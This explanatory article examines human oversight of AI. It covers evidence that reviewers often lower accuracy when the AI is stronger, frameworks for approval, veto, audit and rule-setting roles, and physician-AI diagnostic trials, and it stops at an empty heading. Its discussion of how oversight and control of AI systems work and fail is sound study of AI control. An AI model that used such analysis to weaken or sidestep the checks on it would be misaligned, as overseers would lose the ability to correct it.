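# Human oversight of AI when human involvement lowers the quality of the result

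## When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person has the duty and the power to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. The most familiar form is review, in which a person looks at the system's answer and either accepts it or overrides it with their own. Hospitals use review with software that reads scans, and banks use it with software that scores loan applications.

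Human review can make an AI system's results worse when the system is better at the task than the reviewer, as it now is on a growing number of tasks. The reviewer will catch some of the system's mistakes but will also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. If these new errors outnumber the corrections, people keep control of the system but make its results worse. The case for review assumes that a second look can only help, which was fairly safe to assume while AI systems were worse at the task than the people checking them. Whether people can keep control without lowering quality depends partly on how often review does this damage and what causes it, and researchers have measured both.

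### Three arrangements to compare

On any task with a measurable result, the AI can work alone, a person can work alone, or the two can work together (the pair). Output quality here means whatever measure suits the task, such as accuracy for a diagnosis, forecast error for a prediction, or the patient's health for a treatment.

A person and an AI working together achieve augmentation when they do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either the person or the AI alone. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) write H, AI and HAI for the results of the person, the AI and the pair, so augmentation is HAI > H and synergy is HAI > max(H, AI).

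An experiment that only compares people working with an AI to people working without it can show augmentation, but it can't show synergy or reveal that the person is doing harm. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The workers got 55% right on their own and 69% right when they could see an AI's answers. A manager who saw only those two figures would keep the workers in place. But the AI alone got 73% right, so using its answers without the workers' involvement would have been more accurate.

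Where law or ethics rules out full automation, the proper test is augmentation, meaning whether a person with AI does better than a person without it. Measuring how well the AI does alone is still worthwhile, because an organisation can then see how much its human review lowers quality. Few organisations seem to know this. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, and the article recommends randomised trials of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

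### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since one experiment yields several when it tests several kinds of help or several measures of success.

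The analysis used Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value means the pair did worse.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
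| Pair against person alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The same, in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

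The first two rows come from the same experiments. People did much better with AI than without it, but they still did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Across all 370 effect sizes, human-AI pairs did better than the AI alone by an average of 0.30, though the interval just includes zero. The average was positive because the AI was weaker than the person in about a third of the comparisons. Where the AI was stronger, the pairs did worse than the AI alone, with a medium-sized effect. This second case is the one that matters for oversight of a strong system.

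In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on how well the person judged when to trust it. This may be why it matters so much whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Malone guessed, in comments to MIT Sloan, that someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing whose answer to trust. Someone who is worse at the task has less basis for that judgment and overrides the AI in the wrong places.

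The fake-review workers fit this account, and so does a second task from the same experiment, in which people identified birds in photographs. People alone got 81% right, the AI alone got 73%, and the two together got 90%. But Cabrera and colleagues recruited only 25 people for each version of each task. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers that were right 73% of the time, though participants were told 90%. The gain on birds appeared when the screen also warned people which species the AI did badly on. On one pair of similar woodpeckers, where four in five of the prepared answers were wrong, people who saw the answers without a warning did worse than people who had no AI.

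The evidence that decision and creation tasks differ is only suggestive. People chose among options or gave a number in decision tasks, and produced something open-ended, such as a text, in creation tasks. The gain for creation tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, made no reliable difference.

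The results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce, so −0.23 can't be used to predict the effect in any particular clinic or office. Many participants were crowdworkers doing tasks that researchers had chosen for convenience. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors can be extremely harmful, and that it may be worth keeping people in the process if they prevent those errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. This is a serious argument for some human role, but it needs evidence that people do catch the rare errors.

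Finally, the systems are old, and most of these experiments tested image classifiers and simple predictive models. The penalty seemed to fade within the sample, from −0.56 for studies from 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, about zero for 2022 and +0.11 for 2023. A reader at the time could reasonably have expected the problem to go away.

### What later studies changed

The shortfall persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for systems that generate text, images or code, using almost entirely different studies. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.35.

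The second figure rests on much less data than the first. This time experiments could qualify without an AI-alone arm, and only 54 of the 451 had one, supplying 171 effect sizes. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data probably contain some errors. The pipeline also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026. If the earlier pattern holds and losses grow as AI gets further ahead of people, the estimate would understate the loss with newer models. There is even less evidence in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, and in those that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together,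 the pair did not always beat the AI.

One challenge to the pessimistic reading comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave participants feedback afterwards on which answers had been right. With feedback, the pair's result relative to the better of the two alone was +0.12, and without it −0.17, though neither was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper among studies that explained the AI's answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

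This is a fair objection to treating the loss as inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that feedback would remedy it, because no study in the set assigned feedback at random and the +0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with trial-by-trial data and found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That kind of learning brings the pair's performance closer to the AI's but doesn't necessarily raise it any higher.

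The best counterexample is Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which analysed 667 people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71%. The pair did better than GPT-4o alone, so adding a person can improve the result even when the AI is the stronger of the two. Riedl and Weidmann call their headline gain of 24 percentage points synergy, but it is a gain over the person alone and so counts as augmentation in the sense used above. They also applied the same method to an older data set in which people received finished advice and could not discuss it with the AI. There, on every item the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. A reviewer who receives finished outputs is much closer to this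 situation than to a dialogue.

People still know things that the models miss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items the people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

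No such referee exists, and the rules tried in its place did poorly. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations of rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by comparing confidence. Even with the best rule picked afterwards for each, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. Showing people the AI's candidate answers did not help them catch its mistakes either. On items the AI got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without the candidates and 20.6% with them. The tasks were chosen because people and AI both still often err on them, which should favour combining their answers. There is less to gain when one is much more accurate than the other. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a model about 19 points more accurate than people, and combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

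### A worked example

An invented example shows the arithmetic behind these losses. Suppose a service makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a day, and its AI gets 98% of them right, or 9,800 right and 200 wrong.

A competent reviewer now joins the AI. Working unaided, the reviewer would spot 70% of the AI's errors, which is 140, and would wrongly disagree with 10% of its right answers, which is 980. The reviewer would therefore be right on 140 + 8,820 = 8,960 requests, or 89.6%, which is less accurate than the AI.

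In practice, the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, knows that it is usually right, and doesn't always overrule it when they disagree. If the reviewer overrules it in half of the disagreements, they fix 70 errors but change 490 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 10,000 requests reviewed, 9,800 + 70 − 490 = 9,380 now have right answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to 93.8% and errors rise from 200 to 620. A trial without an AI-alone arm would show a gain of 4.2 points over the unaided reviewer.

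Right answers outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so even a modest rate of mistaken disagreement produces far more false alarms than a good rate of detection produces caught errors. Deferring to the AI more often reduces the loss but doesn't produce a gain. If the reviewer acted on only a tenth of the disagreements, they would fix 14 errors and spoil 98 right answers. To help, the reviewer would have to identify which disagreements deserve action.

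Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general condition for this. Take a yes-or-no task on which the AI is the more accurate party, and assume that nobody overturns an answer on which person and AI agree. The pair then beats the AI only if, among the cases where the person's view prevails over the AI's, the AI is wrong more often than right. In the invented service the AI is wrong in 70 of 560 such cases, or one in eight. (Where one kind of error costs more than the other, the break-even point moves.)

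Real clinicians working with an AI come much closer to the AI's accuracy alone, but still tend to fall short of it. Campagner and colleagues checked seven data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, often a simulated one, and then made a final decision. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the two together never did better than the AI alone. Radiologists reading knee scans, for instance, were right 76% of the time alone and the AI 80%, but together they reached 77%. The radiologists kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases. In the other three data sets, the clinicians started out at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together did better than either alone.

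The reviewer in the invented service can recognise 140 of the AI's 200 daily errors, and may be the only person who could notice if the AI starts failing in a new way. But when the reviewer reads every request and corrects whatever looks wrong, the service makes more errors than the AI would alone. What should the reviewer do instead?

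## Contributing, approving and vetoing are different roles

The reviewer in the invented service can stop a bad answer from going out, and also decides what goes out in its place. All the errors they add come from choosing the replacement. An organisation could still let reviewers stop the system without having them choose what to send instead.

### Gates and switches

Many writers on oversight use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can't produce an output that takes effect without some action by that person. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override an output, or to alter the process itself. Baum and Laux compare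 the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this changes the person's role in kind, although on the scale it is only one more small increase in the machine's authority. If the operator falls asleep, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system carries on with nobody in charge. Requiring approval is therefore safer where acting wrongly is much worse than not acting, as with firing a weapon, and a veto is safer where delay does the harm.

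A person on the loop can act at different times. In synchronous oversight, they watch the system as it runs and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, they review logs every day or week, after the outputs have taken effect, and change how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory oversight, they set limits and permissions before the system runs and revise them after seeing how it behaves. They can change a particular output only in synchronous oversight. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight may still work for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

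They also count a batch of decisions as synchronous if someone reviews it before release. That label fits only if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone has reviewed it. If the batch waits for the review, the reviewer is a gate by their definition.

A manager who must sign every decision is a gate too, even if the signature is routine. A watcher whose agreement isn't required and who never intervenes is harder to classify. This person doesn't change any of the system's outputs. Baum and Laux still count the watching as worthwhile, because the watcher would have intervened if an output had been defective. But an alert watcher and an inattentive one leave identical records as long as nothing goes wrong.

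A person's role depends on the decision, so one person can hold several roles. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a gate for lane changes. The car chooses a route around traffic unless the driver objects, so for routing the driver is a switch. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so no driver oversees that decision as it happens. But if someone can adjust the brakes' sensitivity, perhaps within legal limits, that person has anticipatory control over the car's future emergency stops.

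### Why approval is often contribution in disguise

Baum and Laux count even a bare click as a contribution, because the process can't finish without it. A narrower meaning is more useful here, in which a contribution is input that shapes the content of an output, such as a doctor's opinion or a corrected figure. In practice, an approval gate often counts as a contribution even in this narrower sense, although the approver only says yes or no.

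When an approver vetoes a yes-or-no decision, they in effect give the opposite answer. If the AI proposes to grant a loan and the approver refuses, the applicant doesn't get it. With open-ended work, such as a report, a veto sends the draft back until it suits the approver. Over time, the people who run the system learn what the approver will accept and set it up accordingly, so the approver's taste shapes even drafts that are never rejected.

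An approver who wants good reasons for each approval has to redo much of the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each, and could choose their own approach. They often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to use what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The study consisted of workshops with four small groups, so it is better evidence about how oversight feels than about how well each approach works.

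An approver can avoid contributing by agreeing to everything, but then the approval step only adds delay. They can also check only a narrow question, such as whether an action is reversible or within budget, without assessing the quality of the answer. This still gives them real control, and it requires much less knowledge than judging the whole output.

The car's brakes show that a person can control a system without contributing to its decisions. A person determines the conditions under which the car brakes but takes no part in each decision to brake. Baum and Laux go further and argue that an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary link in the decision. They also require an overseer to be prepared and able to reduce the system's risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

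### What makes control real

A switch helps only if someone can use it well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that rates university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard a rating and report the problem. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections as a matter of course.
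- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due. A personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and police the fairness of the hiring tool may find that the two duties conflict.

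On this account, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions, and someone who lacks any of the three conditions for responsibility shouldn't take the blame.

The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because this varies by setting. For a system that is better than its overseer, epistemic access is the hardest condition to meet. The reviewer in the invented service has a working override button and may be alert and conscientious, but can't tell which disagreements deserve action, so more authority wouldn't help. Sterz and colleagues point out that some safeguards can even backfire, since overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through to avoid explaining themselves.

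Economists have studied a version of this problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because her own choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

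In their model, the boss's best project would earn her a profit of B. With probability E she learns enough to identify it, and she picks it. Otherwise she relies on the subordinate, who with probability e knows enough to propose his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α runs up to 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Learning costs her effort g(E), so her expected payoff is

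EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The boss keeps learning until the gain from knowing slightly more, (1 − αe)B, no longer exceeds the extra cost. If α and e are both 0.5, that gain is 0.75B. If α is 0.95 and e is 0.98, it is only 0.069B. As the adviser becomes more capable and trustworthy, the boss has less reason to find things out for herself, and her real authority shrinks though she keeps all her rights. Aghion and Tirole also show that she is more likely to approve without looking when she has too many subordinates or too little time.

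The comparison with AI has limits. Much of the model concerns a subordinate who works harder when he expects the boss to leave him alone, and software has no obvious equivalent to this. The boss in the model also knows when she is ignorant and is never wrong when informed. Human reviewers can be confident but wrong, so they can do worse than she does.

Still, an uninformed boss can sometimes avoid a harmful project. Suppose one of the possible projects would do her serious harm, and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She can refuse to approve any proposal until he proves that it isn't that one, though this works only if she can check the proof. She still won't know which project is best, but she will have ruled out the harmful one.

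A boss can also let a subordinate start without approval and keep the right to stop him later. Because stopping a running project is costly, she does it only when a lot is at stake. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and compare it to a president who governs freely but can face impeachment. It gives the boss less control than requiring prior approval, but more than handing over the decision entirely. Her role is now only to stop the project or let it continue, and she uses her limited knowledge in the few cases where it matters most.

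### Control over many outputs at once

Someone who can't reliably judge a single AI output may still be able to judge the system's performance over many. A radiologist may have little basis for overruling an accurate AI on a particular head scan, but a colleague who compares a month of its reports with confirmed diagnoses can see that it has begun to miss bleeds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a general framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework separates the task layer, where the AI and any users do the work, from an oversight layer, which monitors that work and intervenes in it.

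They then divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects a report. Systemic oversight covers patterns over time and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their hospital example, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions it handles badly, without anyone having to reread every scan.

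Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They list three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and synergy. Since human-AI pairs rarely beat an AI that is stronger than the human, an organisation would be unwise to make its oversight depend on synergy.

Dividing the work between two designated overseers creates a risk that each will leave a problem to the other, as the researchers found when they applied the framework to hiring. They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and these cases showed that people can use it to plan oversight. It is still unknown whether using it reduces harm.

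The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that machines would cause harm for which nobody was responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed it into a philosophical account with two conditions that a system must meet. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, is that its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of what it does.

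*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking treats control as mainly a matter of whether the system's behaviour changes along with people's reasons and goals, whereas engineers usually think of control as a causal link between an operator and a machine. An emergency brake that nobody can override in time could pass this test if it responds to the dangers people care about and the engineers who set it understood the consequences. Having a driver at the wheel is not enough to pass if the car ignores those dangers.

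This account explains how people could control a system without touching its outputs, but it is difficult to apply. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, notes that someone must first decide which moral reasons count, and whose. A hospital's managers, doctors and patients may disagree. Tracking can also fail while a system is running, and someone then needs the power and knowledge to step in.

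### Reasons for a human role other than accuracy

So far the person's job has been to prevent bad results, but organisations and lawmakers involve people for other reasons too. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible roles, and only the corrective role is mainly about getting better answers. In the other eight, a person may

- take over or shut the system down in an emergency (resilience)
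- give reasons for a decision (justification)
- protect the dignity of those it affects
- carry responsibility for it (accountability)
- slow the process down (friction)
- connect the system with its users (interface)
- keep a job that would otherwise disappear (the "warm body" role)
- serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks (the "stand-in" role).

Human correction helps most when the system is often wrong. Michigan once used software that accused people of benefit fraud and took money from their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. That large improvement doesn't show how much a reviewer would add to a system that is right 98% of the time.

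Several of the other purposes can justify a gate even if it lowers accuracy. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades specifically to slow down high-frequency trading. Dignity is a more disputed justification. On the strong view, respect for a person requires that another human decide their case, even if this lowers accuracy. On the weaker view, people need someone who will listen to their circumstances and let them contest the result. An appeal to a human could meet this need while the system decides by default. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but the source of the data affected perceived legitimacy far more than who or what had decided.

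Accountability is the purpose most open to abuse. In 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Steering then passed between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the same system for its other destroyers.

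The captain had formal authority but not the knowledge to use it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues to lawmakers that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. European law already requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so having a person present is not enough.

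An organisation therefore needs to decide what a person is there to do before it can tell whether they are succeeding. A reviewer who lowers accuracy has failed if the purpose was to correct errors, but may still be worth keeping to protect dignity or to slow a process down.

### The roles compared

How much work a role involves depends on how hard each act is and how often someone has to do it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by mental effort. Rejecting or pausing one decision takes the least effort, changing the decision takes more, and changing the rules or thresholds behind it takes still more. The hardest interventions are those whose effects appear only in future cases or spread to other processes. Herrmann derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not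 measure anyone's effort.

The order can reverse when a task is done often. Approving a request may take only 30 seconds, but approving 10,000 a day would take 83 hours, more than ten people's full working days. Writing a good rule may take weeks, but the rule then applies to every request. Herrmann also advises that when people keep making the same correction, someone should consider changing the system permanently.

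Combining roles requires fewer staff but weakens the check, because a person who helps run a process is less able to judge it objectively. Baum and Laux therefore recommend adding an independent overseer at another level. The table treats each role separately. "Case handler" means a person who decides the cases that the system escalates and is therefore a gate for those cases only.

| Role | Does it touch the output? | When does it act? | What must the person know? | How much labour? |
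|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Yes, it shapes the content | Before or while the AI works | Something relevant that the AI lacks or misjudges | High if every case needs input |
| Approver | Yes, wherever a refusal leads to a different result | Before any output takes effect | Whether each output is good enough, or the answer to one narrow question | Some for every case |
| Veto holder | Only the outputs they stop | After the AI decides, before the output takes effect | Which outputs are bad enough to stop | Constant attention, little effort per veto |
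| Case handler | Yes, in escalated cases | Before those outputs take effect | How to decide those cases better than the AI would | Few cases, but often hard ones |
| Auditor | Usually only later outputs | Usually after outputs take effect | How to recognise errors and patterns in a selection | Depends on the size of the selection |
| Rule-setter | Indirectly, by limiting all of them | Before the system runs, and at each revision | Which results are unacceptable, and what a rule will do in practice | Heavy planning, almost none per case |

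## What physicians add to and take away from AI advice

In most medical trials of AI, a physician reads a case, sees the AI's assessment and writes the final diagnosis or treatment plan, so the physician both contributes to the result and approves it. A few trials also scored the AI working alone.

The trials described next all used written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient and written up the findings. The trials therefore test how well physicians use AI advice on information already collected, but don't test the work of gathering that information from a patient.

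### Trials that also scored the AI alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues started the argument with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave physicians written cases based on real patients and let some of them use OpenAI's GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 reached a median score of 76%, against 92% for GPT-4 alone, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Physicians without it had a median of 74%, so access to the model barely helped. One explanation was that doctors did not yet know how to question a chatbot, and almost a third of the participants had never used generative AI. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later trials have mostly found the same ranking.

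In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring to test whether a better interface would close the gap. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. The clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with only conventional resources such as web searches and medical references. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures).

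Clinicians using the new interface did clearly better than unaided clinicians. They still did worse than the AI, but the interface narrowed the gap enough that the remaining difference could be due to chance. The comparison with the AI is also a little unreliable, because the AI listed seven next steps without ranking them and the graders took the first three as its answer.

The trial was too small to settle whether the clinician or the AI should go first, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that would affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. After the second group read the analysis, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

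OpenAI ran a related test for HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of health conversations. Physicians wrote the best answers they could, using models' answers as a reference. They improved on the answers of models from September 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025. The difference between the two rounds was the quality of the drafts, which suggests that physicians have less room to improve an answer by editing it as models get better.

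Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a much stronger model on harder material. They built 100 cases from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Panels, mostly of specialists, rated a long list of possible actions for each case, from clearly needed to dangerous. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked.

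The score combined two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of a plan's recommendations that the panel thought appropriate, and recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan contains. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

with severe errors weighing 24 times as much as mild ones. If all errors weighed the same, a plan with nothing wrong in it that left out half of what the patient needed would have P = 1 and R = 0.5, and would score 0.67.

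Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more made no difference to their scores. In the chats, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations in the chats.

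This is good evidence that physicians have something to add, since the combined plans could beat the AI's only because the physicians had thought of useful actions that the AI had not mentioned. But the result is a calculation that nobody has tested in a trial. It also compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4 as the physicians used it, and the model may do worse with one or two short messages than with the whole case and a careful prompt. The scoring also favours thoroughness. A physician may leave out a counselling or follow-up step because it seems obvious, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an implied action as missing.

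The gap is wider for rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RareLens*, a system that combines the answers of several language models, and tested it with 23 physicians from ten hospitals on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases. A case counted as a success only if every stage was right, from suspecting a rare disease at the first visit to diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases (about 79), physicians with RareLens in 10.0% (about 37) and physicians without it in 0.8% (about 3).

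A criterion this strict magnifies differences because one mistake anywhere fails the case. At the first stage, RareLens flagged 78% of the rare diseases, assisted physicians 57% and unaided physicians 37%, a large gap but much smaller than 79 to 3. Physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's, and Chen and colleagues suspect this made them reluctant to change it.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, offer some support for that suspicion. They tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. It put the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of them. Five junior specialists made their own diagnosis, read PULSE's, and then gave a final one. All five scored lower than PULSE, between 47.6% and 56.1%. Six other doctors, three of them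 still in training, saw PULSE's answers from the start and scored between 45.1% and 62.2%.

Some doctors beat PULSE, although the best was only four cases ahead. The doctors who had PULSE from the start agreed with it less than the others did, so they weren't simply copying it. Where doctors were right and PULSE was wrong, it had often given a rarer or more alarming explanation than the findings supported, such as cancer in a patient whose blood calcium was high from lying still. One senior specialist scored 65.9% without PULSE, so PULSE was not clearly better than that doctor.

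The table collects the results. Each trial had its own measure, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Trial | AI | Person alone | Pair | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Lowest | Higher | Many systems higher still |
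| Chen and colleagues, rare cases | RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | PULSE | 34.6% (junior specialists), 23.4% (residents) | 45.1–62.2% (AI from the start), 47.6–56.1% (AI second) | 57.3% |

### Leaving good advice unused

Physicians most obviously lower the quality of the result when the AI offers a right answer and they don't use it. The NOHARM transcripts show this directly, and the RareLens results suggest the same. When physicians saw RareLens's assessment of whether a patient might have a rare disease, they corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers and changed only 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. The advice was good enough that they would have done better by following it more often.

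Following advice more often helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and records from real clinics in Kenya raise doubts that they can. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe after earning a three-year diploma. In 2024 they could press a button during a visit to get advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these visits. The clinicians had acted on 22% of the AI's beneficial advice and 58% of its harmful advice.

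If they had picked advice at random, the two rates would have been about equal. The difference may be partly due to the kind of advice that was rated harmful, rather than to poor judgment. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and the researchers reviewed the 37 that the panel had marked as major concerns. Many turned out to be judgment calls. Most involved omissions, such as when the AI accepted a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow such advice without changing anything. The review found no patient harmed by the advice.

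The helpful advice that clinicians ignored may matter more. In 362 visits, about a quarter of the total, the clinician's notes contained a risk to the patient and the AI gave helpful guidance, but the clinician didn't follow it. A parallel study of the same clinicians found that they had lost confidence in the tool when it recommended things that didn't fit their clinics, such as drugs they couldn't get. A modest number of bad suggestions may therefore have led clinicians to ignore many good ones.

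### Counting the same evidence twice

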